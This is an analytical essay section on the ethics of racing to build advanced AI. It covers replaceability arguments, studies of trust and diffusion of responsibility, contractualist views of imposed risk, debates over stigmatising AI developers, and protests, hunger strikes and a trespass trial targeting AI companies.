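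Amodei's best answer is that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. This is some evidence of good motives, since a company that cared only about money wouldn't do it, but a well-meaning company can still have a large *r*. Anthropic has also promised outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. They can use it to check whether the company keeps its promises, but not to measure how much faster Google is moving because Anthropic exists.

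### George the chemist

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a man whose situation resembles the one AI companies say they are in. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and the strain of supporting them falls on his wife. An older colleague offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't take it because he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that if George refuses, the laboratory will carry on and the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

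The colleague uses the first two premises of the argument for building AI. If only results count, George should obviously take the job, since his family gains and the weapons research slows down. Williams thought this was the wrong answer, and that anyone who found it obvious had overlooked something.

Bernard Williams argued that consequentialism overlooks people's special responsibility for what they do themselves. In his example, George is offered a job working on weapons he opposes, and a more zealous man will take it if he refuses. Consequentialism implies that George is as responsible for the weapons the other man makes because he refused as for any he would make himself. Williams called this idea negative responsibility and objected that it turns a person into a channel between other people's plans and the best available result. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments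 around which he has built his life, but he would have to drop it as soon as someone else's zeal meant that taking the job would lead to a better result.

Williams accepted that results can matter. In a companion case, a captain is about to have twenty captives shot, but will spare nineteen if a traveller called Jim shoots the other one. Williams thought that Jim should probably shoot, but he objected to treating such questions as easy.

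A common reply is that George puts his own clear conscience ahead of other people's safety. If his replacement develops a weapon that kills a thousand people, their families may not care that George refused to take part. This reply is stronger when the stakes are higher, and few stakes are higher than extinction. Someone who could really have prevented extinction by taking an unpleasant job, but refused on principle, would find that refusal hard to justify.

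But George also has a stronger case for joining than an AI company has for building. He would fill an existing vacancy, while a founder adds another laboratory. He would also slow the research by doing it without enthusiasm, whereas an AI company that wants its competitors to copy its safety practices has to work at least as fast as they do.

The comparison fits individual employees better. If Marks left Anthropic, the company would presumably hire someone else, and he says he works on safety there because he hopes to make extinction less likely. Coxon, who had worked on training the models, argued the opposite when he resigned. In posts that Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces, he asked researchers at AI companies whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". The two men can agree about the danger and about negative responsibility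 and still make different choices, because a safety researcher can more plausibly claim to be lowering the risk than someone who makes the models more capable.

### What people do when someone else would do it anyway

Williams relied on intuition, but Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested how people behave when they can tell themselves that their own choice makes no difference. Participants, mostly students in Bonn, watched a video of mice dying in gas, then chose whether to take €10 and have a healthy young mouse killed or take nothing and let it live.

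In a 2019 manuscript, Falk and colleagues report that 46.0% of the 124 people who decided alone whether to take money and have one mouse killed took the money. Another 128 people decided in groups of eight, without talking to each other. Each group had eight mice, and all eight would die if even one member took the money. In these groups, 58.6% of people took it, and every mouse died. The less likely people thought it was that their own choice would decide the outcome, the more likely they were to choose the killing.

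The difference between 46.0% and 58.6% is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), but a second experiment with different stakes supports it. People chose between €10 for themselves and €15 for children with cancer, and they were again more selfish in groups. In some groups, people decided one after another. Once they learned that somebody before them had made the selfish choice, almost nobody made the generous one. A company that joins a race already under way is in much the same position as the people who decided later.

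The death of every mouse follows mostly from the rules rather than from a moral collapse. Even if people in groups had behaved exactly as they did alone, each group would have had less than a 1% chance that all eight members refused. Where any one person can bring about the harm, even fairly decent people will usually fail to prevent it. The researchers' model gives a better measure of the change in behaviour. It suggests that only about 9% of people would have killed eight mice for €10 if they had been deciding alone.

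Of those who were certain that their choice wouldn't matter, 17.9% still refused the €10, even though refusing saved no mice.

The experiment tests the first premise of the companies' argument but not the second. Nobody could make the mice's deaths less likely by joining in, so taking part had no benefit except the money. Falk and colleagues do mention the fuller argument, citing Boris Johnson, who as Britain's foreign secretary in 2016 defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia by saying that other Western countries would quickly take over the trade, with fewer scruples. They call this a more refined version of the excuse, and suspect that such claims are often excuses rather than sound justifications.

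They also quote Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped to hide Enron's losses before it went bankrupt. Fastow said that if he had refused, the company would have found someone else to do it, then compared this excuse to defending a murder by saying that someone else would have committed it. His remark may explain why the replaceability argument does little to improve a company's image. People readily act on the argument themselves, at least when the choice is between €10 and a mouse's life, but they have also heard many guilty people use it.

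### Whom people trust

Some people distrust a person for reasoning like a consequentialist, whatever the person decides to do. Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett tested this in 2016 in *Inference of Trustworthiness from Intuitive Moral Judgments*. Across five studies, participants judged people who gave opinions on moral dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Participants rated those who opposed pushing him as more moral and more trustworthy, and handed them more money in a game where the recipient could keep it all.

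This makes sense if you imagine the other person as a friend, because someone who would sacrifice an innocent person to save more people might one day sacrifice you.

Participants also cared how people reached their decision. Among people who would sacrifice one person to save five, participants had more trust in those who found the choice difficult. When the potential victim had said whether he wanted to live or die, participants preferred people who respected his wishes, even if that meant killing him.

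Executives who agonise in public may therefore earn some trust, as Tetlock's hospital administrator did. But the second result is unfavourable to them, because most Americans have told pollsters they want AI companies to slow down.

Everett, Crockett and two colleagues followed this up in 2018 with *The Costs of Being Consequentialist*, four studies with 2,086 participants. They separated two attitudes that consequentialists usually hold together: a willingness to harm some people for the sake of others, and impartial concern, which means giving a stranger's welfare the same weight as a friend's. Participants clearly distrusted the willingness to harm. Impartial concern bothered them less, and they disliked it mainly in a friend or spouse. They showed no preference against a political leader who cared about everybody equally.

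The head of an AI company is more like a political leader than a spouse, so people needn't object when Amodei says he is weighing the welfare of all humanity. They are more likely to object if they think he is willing to sacrifice them for it. He would deny this, and the footbridge case isn't a close match. There, the man's death is what saves the others, whereas no AI company needs anyone to die for its plan to succeed. Extinction would be a side effect that defeated the plan, and people generally judge side effects less harshly than deaths that serve as a means.

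Neither paper covers judgements of companies, or cases where the person judging is in danger. An American who reads that Anthropic accepts some risk of killing everyone is in the position of the man who could be pushed off the footbridge, not of an onlooker. That position seems unlikely to make people more trusting.

### Consent, and who gets the gains

Part of Coxon's complaint about his former employer doesn't depend on the size of the risk. He called entering the last stage of the race a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". Similarly, good odds alone wouldn't entitle a surgeon to operate on someone who refused. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* makes the point more mildly, allowing that the benefits may outweigh the risks but adding that the decision arguably deserves a more democratic process.

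The companies can reply that no technology has ever had everyone's consent. Nobody asked the people living near the first railways, and one person's veto would have stopped all of them. Staying out also harms people who didn't agree to it, such as patients who will die of a disease that AI might have cured. Unanimous consent is therefore too much to ask, but consent still matters, because societies can agree to things collectively through means such as laws, licences and elections. Amodei accepts that society "must have a say" in how people use the technology, and says that a slower pace would leave more time for that debate. A critic could ask why the companies should keep building during the debate.

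Another objection is that the gains are unequal. A farmer in Malawi faces the same risk of extinction as an Anthropic shareholder but can expect far less of the profit. Executives can rightly point out that they and their children would die too, which counts against the idea that they are indifferent. But sharing a risk, as a drunk driver does with his passengers, shows that you are willing to take it but doesn't settle whether you may take it for others.

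The gains also depend on age and health, even if companies share them generously. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. For someone in his father's position, getting a cure two years sooner could easily be worth an extra percentage point of extinction risk. A healthy ten-year-old gains almost nothing from the earlier cure and has seventy years of life to lose. The companies choose one speed of AI development for both, and adding up everyone's benefits hides how much their interests differ.

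### Contractualist accounts of risk

Contractualism is the best-developed alternative to adding up benefits. In T. M. Scanlon's version, from 1998, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for living together. Each person can object on their own behalf, and the principle has to withstand the strongest individual objection. Mild convenience for a million people therefore can't justify one person's death, although it could if benefits were simply added up.

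Risk is difficult for this theory because it isn't obvious whether to weigh people's objections before or after the outcome is known. Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) uses the example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves all of them but leaves each with a damaged leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about a thousand will die. If we weigh objections afterwards, the objection of those thousand defeats everyone else's. Frick thinks we should compare each child's prospects beforehand, which makes the second vaccine better for every child.

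Frick's method seems to help AI companies. In the example where the risk falls from 12% to 11%, the company's existence improves everyone's prospects, so nobody seems to have grounds to object. Extinction also doesn't raise the problem that makes the vaccine case hard, where an unlucky minority die while the rest benefit.

However, the answer depends on what people are comparing. Contractualists test general principles, and the companies' principle would be something like "you may expose everyone to a grave risk if someone less careful would otherwise do so". All the companies in the race could appeal to this principle at once by pointing to one another. People could reasonably reject it in favour of a principle that forbids every company to build until it can show that doing so is safe. The companies would answer that some of their rivals won't obey that principle, and that we also need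 principles for a world in which others break the rules. Many contractualist theories do have this gap. The argument then depends again on *s* and *r*, since potential victims would have reason to allow an exception only for a company that actually lowers their risk.

In *Risking and Wronging* (2015), Rahul Kumar argues that people who face a risk and escape unharmed can still have been wronged, if someone failed to treat them as they were entitled to expect. If a driver speeds past a school and hits nobody, the parents still have a complaint. On this view, a company could wrong the public even if superintelligence turns out to be harmless. But ordinary driving also puts children at risk, and we don't think that every driver wrongs them. People can legitimately expect proper care, so the dispute is over whether the companies are taking it. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic doesn't yet have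 a plan for aligning superintelligence makes it harder for the company to claim that it is taking proper care.

In *Imposing Risk* (2017), John Oberdiek argues that the wrong in imposing a risk on people is that it restricts their autonomy by narrowing their acceptable options. If someone buries traps in a field, a walker who misses them all has still lost something, because some of the paths that looked open to her were not safe. Most risks leave people some safe options, such as moving away from a chemical plant or refusing to fly, but people have no such way to avoid a risk of human extinction.

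A company can answer that its rivals' work has already left the public with no safe option. If so, the company isn't taking one away by building, and it may even be reducing some of the risks. But it is also adding new ones, and the public might reasonably want someone other than the company to assess them.

### Consequentialists who would stop, and voters who would race

Some of the strongest opponents of building argue almost entirely from results, so the dispute is not simply between consequentialists who favour building and ordinary people who oppose it. Scher and colleagues list the losses from an international halt, including useful AI that nobody would develop and America's lead, but support a halt because they think the alternative is worse. They also point out that society insists on strict precautions in the nuclear industry and many other fields against dangers hundreds of times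 less likely than a 10% chance of extinction.

Amodei asks whether the world is better with Anthropic than without it, while they ask whether it is better if everyone races or if nobody does. A person can consistently believe that Anthropic lowers the risk in a race and that the race should end. Even Coxon's objection is partly about results, since he said that rushing to solve alignment would require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". He thinks there are better ones, and is optimistic that companies can coordinate.

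Amodei rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense because researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time about controlling stronger ones. He now wants to slow down, and in September 2026 he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. This is a consequentialist argument for slowing his own company's work, and it relies on the same kind of estimate as his argument for starting the company.

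Consequentialists who count future generations have even more reason for patience. In 2003 Nick Bostrom calculated that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years in humanity's expansion into space if it reduced existential risk by one percentage point. By that standard, getting a cure for cancer two years sooner matters very little. Many people find this conclusion monstrous, including many who would welcome a slower pace for other reasons.

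Other consequentialists distrust the calculation because of who is doing it. In a 2008 essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that evolution has made people good at convincing themselves that they should take power for everybody's benefit. Someone who cares only about results and knows they have this tendency has a reason to follow strict rules, even when breaking them seems to save lives. A consequentialist can share the ordinary suspicion of people who say they must do something dangerous for the greater good.

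Much of the public uses a replaceability argument of its own. Most Americans in the CBS poll said the US must develop AI faster than China. Some may simply want their country to win, which is not a replaceability argument. Others seem to accept the companies' first two premises, with China as the less careful builder.

A voter who thinks this way about China can still reject the argument when Anthropic makes it about its American rivals. The US government can't order a company in Hangzhou to stop, but it could order all the American companies to stop on the same day. When Anthropic says that OpenAI would carry on without it, the voter may well reply that somebody should stop OpenAI too.

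## Whether the people who build AI should be shamed

Voters who want OpenAI stopped usually want a government to do it. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, thinks the public could do much of this itself by making AI research a disgraceful career. Most of the people who argue with him about this also fear extinction, and some want the companies to stop. They disagree about whether shaming the builders would help.

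### How stigma might slow AI

Miller first predicted a backlash rather than proposing one, in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), his entry for a contest on whether anyone would build AGI by 2043. He argued that most forecasters ask how hard the technical problems are and assume that talent and money will keep flowing in. Stigma, a loss of social standing attached to an occupation or organisation, could cut off both. He expected lost jobs, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence to provoke it, and fear of extinction to add to the anger.

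He took no position then on whether this would be good, but by September 2025 he wanted it to happen. In a speech to conservatives in Washington, published as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*, he called for "a global campaign to stigmatize and ostracize anyone trying to build ASI", meaning superintelligence.

Stigma would first make it more expensive for AI companies to hire and keep researchers. If their friends and parents think their work is evil, some researchers will quit and others will want more money to stay. Higher salaries can't repair a researcher's relationship with his family, though. Miller thinks AI researchers would be easy to shame, because they have always had high status and could move to well-paid jobs in cybersecurity or games. Disapproval also spreads by association, so investors, chip suppliers and law firms might cut ties with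 the companies too.

Shaming AI developers could also make the law more effective. Police officers and inspectors would have to enforce any limit on AI against rich people with strong reasons to cheat, and Miller doubts they will do so unless they believe the limit is morally right. He suggests that prosecutors could use existing laws against reckless endangerment if enough people believed that AGI research put them in danger without their consent.

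Finally, people who disapprove may keep quiet because they think few others agree. Miller has argued in online discussions that most people are already worried about AI and need to learn that they are the majority. An experiment in Saudi Arabia shows that correcting this kind of mistake can change what people do. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott reported in 2020 that most young married men in their sample privately approved of women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. The researchers told some of the men the true figure, and 32% of that group signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the others. Months later, the wives of the men who had been told were more likely to have applied for a job.

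However, the Saudi men had a specific decision to make at home, and most Americans face no comparable decision about superintelligence. The majority may also be smaller than Miller thinks. Polls show that most Americans distrust AI companies' leaders and want slower development, but someone can hold both views without thinking that a programmer at Anthropic deserves to lose her friends.

Miller's own comparison suggests that stigma could shrink the AI field but leave it to the people who care least what the public thinks. He writes that researchers in controversial fields such as behaviour genetics have faced stigma for decades, and that those who remain are unusually stubborn and thick-skinned. Similarly, Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber found that work people consider immoral paid more, and that the participants in their laboratory experiment who minded immoral behaviour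 least were the most likely to end up doing such work. A campaign that drove out the most conscientious staff first could slow a company down and still make it more dangerous.

### Speaking plainly without shaming anyone

Nate Soares makes a different proposal from Miller's. He wants people to be much blunter about the danger. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so someone who sounds embarrassed to mention extinction makes the belief seem embarrassing. He describes a dinner at which he had urged the guests to speak their minds to an elected official. Their boldest comment was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that a greater worry was superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

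His main evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* before publication. He and his co-author asked about seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied, and most elected officials declined to comment, including some who praised the book in private. These responses suggest that blunt language doesn't put off every serious reader. They are weaker evidence about the general public, and the message test suggests the opposite, since it found existential risk the weakest theme for mobilising people.

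Soares and a friend who helped draft SB 1047, a California AI bill, drew opposite lessons from its failure. The friend thought a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares thought the bill was already too mild to be credible, because people who expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports. He noticed that Ted Cruz and JD Vance had attacked AI regulation as a threat to competition, as if AI were an ordinary young industry. He concedes that the episode fits both explanations and so isn't evidence for either.

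One person who replied to Soares's essay warned that listeners who don't find the danger obvious feel taken for idiots when a speaker treats it as obvious. Soares answered that he was asking speakers to be plain about what they believe and had no objection to politeness. A speaker can tell a senator exactly what she believes, add that he needn't agree, and offer to work with him on something else.

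By this standard, an AI company can speak courageously about the technology while building it. Soares's examples of courageous speech include a developer who says that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence, that all the companies should ideally shut down, and that he is building it anyway because he expects to do it better than the next person. Soares allows that building it may be cowardly, but he counts the statement as courageous if the developer means it.

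Miller thinks such frankness is incomplete. He argued in reply to Soares that parents would denounce anyone they believed was threatening their children, so people who describe a threat to everyone and then speak politely of those behind it sound as if they don't believe in it. Soares made much the same complaint about a mild bill. But people often separate a danger from blame for it. A doctor can tell a patient that smoking will probably kill him without calling the cigarette maker's employees evil, and the patient has no reason to think the doctor is insincere.

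### Condemning the work or the person

Several people who answered Miller were willing to call the work evil but not everyone who does it. One of them cited a story in the Talmud about Rabbi Meir, who prayed for the deaths of hooligans who were tormenting him. His wife, Berurya, told him to pray for them to repent instead, because a psalm calls for an end to sins, not sinners. The respondent also argued that people who are told their work is evil can still resign, but telling them that they are evil implies that resigning wouldn't change what they are.

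Miller replied that people worried about AI had tried friendly persuasion for a decade, and some had even joined the companies to make them more careful, but the companies had only sped up. He also thinks the blame is personal, because the companies pay people enough to ignore their own scruples. But he would welcome back, after a period of shame and ostracism, anyone who blew the whistle on a former employer.

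Psychologists similarly distinguish guilt ("I did a bad thing") from shame ("I am a bad person"). In a 2014 study, June Tangney, Jeffrey Stuewig and Andres Martinez measured how prone several hundred inmates of an American jail were to each feeling, then checked who had reoffended in the year after release. Inmates prone to guilt reoffended less. Proneness to shame had mixed effects. It led some inmates to blame others for what they had done, and those inmates reoffended more, but when it didn't lead to blaming others, it seemed to hold people back from reoffending. The study measured temperament and didn't test what happens when strangers shame someone. Still, it gives some reason to expect that an AI researcher who feels attacked as a person will blame someone else, and the replaceability argument makes it easy to blame rival companies.

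When one forum user compared AI developers to murderers, another suggested that "mass manslaughterer" would be more accurate. The legal term "manslaughter" is less inflammatory and better fits the charge of recklessness, since the developers don't intend to kill anyone, as murderers usually do.

### Whether hostility makes a catastrophe likelier

Andrew Critch (2026), a mathematician who works on AI, argues in *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* that hostility can itself increase the risk of extinction. He distinguishes conflict, in which people may still look for a deal that suits both sides, from enmity, in which they have stopped looking. If activists keep telling two groups that each wants to destroy the other, both become more likely to believe it and to strike first. His public example is a post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that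 AI executives would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could.

Hostile talk could lead a company to race even if it would prefer a joint slowdown. In a made-up example, a company values a joint slowdown at 10, racing at 6 whatever its rival does, and slowing down alone at 0. It does better by slowing down only if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do the same. If hostile talk lowers its estimate from 70% to 50%, it will race.

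But stigma could also make racing less attractive. If disgrace and lost staff cut the value of racing from 6 to 4, the company needs only a 40% chance that its rival will slow down, so even the lower estimate is enough. Critch and Miller could each be right about one of these effects, and the outcome depends on which is larger.

Critics of Critch's post raised several other objections:

- Enmity is sometimes one-sided. If the companies already treat the public as an obstacle, warning the public may help it more than staying friendly would.
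- A group that can hit back has more to bargain with.
- People who avoid saying that two executives loathe each other may leave governments relying on cooperation that won't happen.

Critch agreed that it can help people to know who their enemies are, but he didn't think Yudkowsky was helping them do that. Yudkowsky had also attacked Hegseth's position, which Critch thought set both sides against each other. Another participant read the same post as a warning to political leaders in general.

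Public condemnation didn't prevent cooperation in September 2026. The heads of rival companies backed Amodei's call for a slower pace within days of Coxon's posts. Coxon may have helped bring that about, or the executives may have been planning it already. Coxon condemned a gamble and didn't call his former colleagues monsters, so the episode is better evidence about the effects of plain speaking than about those of ostracism.

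### Onlookers, and people who work on safety

Shaming can also go wrong if it starts too early. One of Miller's critics used meat-eating as an example. Disapproval deters the few people who eat meat in a place where most are vegetarians. But where almost everybody eats meat, an activist who calls meat-eaters evil forces onlookers to decide whether the bad person is the meat-eater or the activist, and they will usually decide it is the activist.

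In a 2012 paper, Julia Minson and Benoît Monin reported that 47% of meat-eaters gave at least some negative words when asked what they associated with vegetarians. In a second study, meat-eaters rated vegetarians less favourably if they had first thought about how vegetarians would judge them. These findings apply only partly to AI, because the participants belonged to the group being criticised. Most people don't build AI, so they can watch someone scold OpenAI without feeling scolded, unless the campaign also criticises people who use chatbots.

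In his talk, Miller listed rationalists, a community that has produced many of the arguments about extinction, among the people who see superintelligence as a new god. Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk, objected that the talk demonised much of the AI safety community and that its audience would now discount the people who had studied the danger most. He also thought it described AI as a liberal project, which might lead liberals to defend it. Miller answered that he adapts his case to each audience's values, and would talk to liberals about inequality. That may work when only the intended audience hears the speech, but he published this one, so liberals can read it too.

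The dispute about safety researchers is partly about wording. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, supports stigmatizing people responsible for building superintelligence but not everyone "associated with" it, such as people who work on self-driving cars or on stopping AI. Miller said he largely agreed. He advises a company that uses AI for matchmaking, so he has his own reasons to want the stigma limited to fewer people.

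They had not settled what to do about safety staff inside AI companies. Miller thinks much of their work mainly makes the companies look responsible. People who believe the research can reduce the danger would want those researchers to stay. One of them, who works on alignment at OpenAI, joined the discussion and said he doubted the tactic would work. Some participants had brought up Adolf Eichmann, and he said such comparisons made him less willing to talk to them. He is one person with an obvious interest in the answer, but he belongs to the group the campaign is supposed to persuade.

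Miller rejects violence and has said that the right amount of stigma would pause AI for decades without getting anyone hurt. Another supporter of a backlash doubted that anyone could control stigma so precisely.

### What happened in other industries

Tobacco provides the best evidence that attacking an industry can change behaviour. From 2000, the American "truth" campaign ran advertisements that showed cigarette companies as manipulative. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues compared places where teenagers had seen more of the advertisements with places where they had seen fewer, and estimated that the campaign accounted for about 22% of the fall in youth smoking between 1999 and 2002. But the campaign reduced the number of customers, whereas Miller wants to reduce the number of workers and investors.

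Stigma does seem to make hiring and raising capital more expensive. In a survey that the economist Robert Frank published in 1996, 88% of Cornell students said they would rather write advertisements for the American Cancer Society than for Camel cigarettes, and on average they wanted about $24,000 a year more to switch. The jobs were hypothetical, and students may be less principled when they need a real income. Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found in 2009 that pension funds and similar institutions held fewer shares in alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies, and that those shares earned higher returns, as one would expect if the companies had to offer more to attract investors. Later researchers attributed the higher returns to ordinary financial characteristics of the companies. Either way, cigarette makers have remained very profitable despite decades of stigma.

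It is less clear whether shaming has worked against fossil fuel companies. Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury reviewed campaigns urging investors to sell their shares in unpopular industries, and concluded in 2013 that the sales themselves did little damage. They thought stigma mattered more, since restrictive laws had followed almost every campaign they examined. But campaigners tend to choose industries that are already unpopular, so some of those laws might have passed anyway. The number of American undergraduates studying petroleum engineering fell by about three-quarters in the decade after 2014, but oil prices had crashed that year, which would put students off regardless of their views on climate change. American oil production still reached record levels.

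Miller's examples are weaker than he suggests. He writes that it was fairly easy to ban chemical weapons after the horrors of the First World War. But the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only their use, not their development, and the United States and the Soviet Union built up huge stocks. A treaty against making and keeping them came into force only in 1997. Landmines, which he has also mentioned, show how stigma can fade when people fear a rival. In 2025, five European countries that border Russia moved to leave the treaty that bans landmines. Voters who fear China's AI might likewise want to abandon a ban on superintelligence.

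The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied nuclear weapons designers at Livermore, California, in the 1980s, when protesters regularly gathered outside their laboratory. He found that the designers generally believed their work helped prevent war, and that living among colleagues who agreed helped sustain that belief. Anthropic's staff have a similar reason for thinking their work protects people, so outside criticism may have little effect on those who accept that reasoning.

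The clearest case in the AI industry of disapproval changing a company's behaviour involved military work at Google. In 2018 thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. But other contractors, including Palantir, continued the work, and Google dropped its promise in 2025.

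Most evidence on hiring at AI companies is about where people choose to work within the industry. The investment firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Anthropic's reputation for caution may be one reason, but it was also growing quickly and its shares were gaining value. Amodei would see this as an example of his Race to the Top. For Miller this is disappointing, because an engineer who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic is still building AI.

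## Protests, boycotts, resignations and attacks

An engineer who dislikes what OpenAI does can move to Anthropic, but people outside the industry have had to object in other ways. Since 2024, some have blocked office doors, refused food or cancelled subscriptions. Most actions explicitly about extinction were small, often with a few dozen people or fewer. Only one campaign claims millions of supporters, and it began as a protest about Donald Trump.

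### Demonstrations and blockades

PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international agreement to pause training of the most powerful models until someone can show that they are safe. The group fears human extinction, but its protests are often about narrower complaints. In June 2025, about 60 people held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office. They accused Google of breaking a promise to governments to be open about its safety tests, a complaint that people who dismiss the risk of extinction could share.

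In February 2026 PauseAI and another group, Pull the Plug, brought a few hundred people to the part of London where several AI companies have offices. The marchers' concerns ranged from low-quality AI-generated content online to human extinction, so the turnout doesn't show how many came because of extinction.

Stop AI, based in the San Francisco Bay Area, is more radical and much smaller. According to KALW's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025), the group wants a permanent global ban on developing superintelligence and claims that further AI development will cause human extinction. Its members say they are nonviolent but are willing to break the law. Police have arrested several of them since 2024 for blockading AI offices and for other protests.

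About 20 members of Stop AI gathered outside San Francisco's City Hall when one of them went on trial in 2026. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that no other news outlet came in response to the group's press release. The defendant blamed short notice and said many people were probably watching online. Tens of millions of Americans tell pollsters that AI might destroy humanity, yet a group with that message struggles to draw a crowd in the city where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. That fits The Argument's poll, in which few of the voters who expected extinction put AI among their top two issues.

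Not every office protest is clearly about extinction. On 10 August 2026, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before the authorities removed them. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the occupation as "protesting AI", which could refer to almost any complaint about the technology.

### The hunger strikes of September 2025

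Guido Reichstadter, a Stop AI activist, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco at the start of September 2025. He wanted Dario Amodei to meet him, acknowledge the existential risks of AI and call for an end to its development. Amodei had not replied when Reichstadter ended the strike after 30 days. Reichstadter told Gazetteer SF that he stopped because his "body was beginning to shut down".

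Amodei had already done part of what Reichstadter asked when he signed the extinction statement in 2023. The two men largely agreed about the danger, so Reichstadter's complaint during his hunger strike outside Amodei's office was mostly that Amodei was building AI anyway.

A few days later Michaël Trazzi began a second strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London, and Denys Sheremet joined him. They made a milder demand, asking Demis Hassabis to say publicly that his company would stop developing more advanced models if the other leading companies agreed to stop too. Trazzi ended his strike after about a week because of his health.

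This demand is a good test of the replaceability argument. A company that builds only because others would build anyway loses nothing by making the promise, which would apply only once the others had stopped. A company that refuses must have some other reason, such as doubting that anyone could check whether its rivals had stopped, or wanting the benefits of AI soon. Hassabis made no such commitment during the strike. In January 2026 he told an interviewer at Davos that he would favour a pause if every company and country joined in, but that was four months later, and there is little reason to credit the strikers.

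### A jury hears the argument

On Saturday 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS AFTER CHAINING DOORS*, police told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, but they refused. The police cited them, and the chain was removed.

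One of them was Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher from Berkeley in her late sixties who had spent short periods in jail over protests about nuclear disarmament and international conflicts. She became the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco, on four misdemeanour charges: trespassing, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse.

Kaufmyn protested because of the risk of human extinction, and particularly because the companies know about it. She cited Altman's remark that the worst case for AI is "lights out for all of us". In NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail Tells OpenAI, Anthropic And Meta*, she says the chief executives "know the dangers, and they are pursuing it anyway", and calls this "unconscionable and reprehensible". Few people have expressed moral condemnation, rather than fear or distrust, so clearly.

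Her lawyer planned a necessity defence, which excuses a crime if the defendant committed it to prevent a more serious harm. Her legal team also subpoenaed Altman, and an investigator served the papers on him in November 2025 while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. A court quashed the subpoena the next month. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified for her. He argued that developers should have to meet rigorous safety guarantees before building more capable systems, according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'*.

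In June 2026 the jury rejected Kaufmyn's argument and convicted her on all four counts. The judge then dismissed the count of interfering with a business over free speech concerns, as her lawyer explains in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. He sentenced her to 14 days in jail, in practice seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She also had to pay fines and fees or work them off with 128 hours of community service. She went to jail on 14 August. Her supporters believe she is the first person jailed for protesting against AI.

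The conviction doesn't show that the jurors dismissed the risk of extinction. California's standard jury instructions set several conditions for a necessity defence, including that the defendant acted in an emergency, that she had no adequate legal alternative, and that a reasonable person would have thought the act necessary. A juror could be terrified of superintelligence and still convict, because the police had offered Kaufmyn a legal alternative a few feet away and because locking one door on a Saturday would hardly delay the technology. Kaufmyn more or less took the verdict as the jury's opinion of the risk. She said she felt "a wave of grief" after the conviction because her peers hadn't understood the danger, IBTimes UK reports.

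The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the jury had rejected the idea that protesters are allowed to endanger public safety as a means to an end. That is closer to what the jurors had to decide, though they too may have had simpler reasons. They were judging Kaufmyn and did not have to decide whether OpenAI was reckless.

Kaufmyn's defence also closely resembles the companies' own case for building. She said that doing something normally wrong would help to prevent something far worse, and AI companies say the same about building a technology that might kill everyone. The legal conditions for her defence would be awkward for the companies, because they would have to show that they had no better alternative, such as lobbying for a halt, and that a reasonable person would agree that they had to build. They might succeed, though they haven't had to make that case to a jury.

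Kaufmyn's conviction is a single verdict on rather weak facts, and juries sometimes accept this kind of defence. In 2008 an English jury acquitted six Greenpeace activists who had damaged a coal power station's chimney and argued that they were protecting other property from climate change. However, English law gave them a different defence from Kaufmyn's, and the link between coal and warming was better established than the link between OpenAI and extinction.

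Kaufmyn and her fellow organisers had already begun demonstrating outside City Hall when the court ordered her to keep away from OpenAI. She said the politicians there are "the ones that need to stop those companies". Most voters who want AI companies restrained would probably agree that this is a job for politicians.

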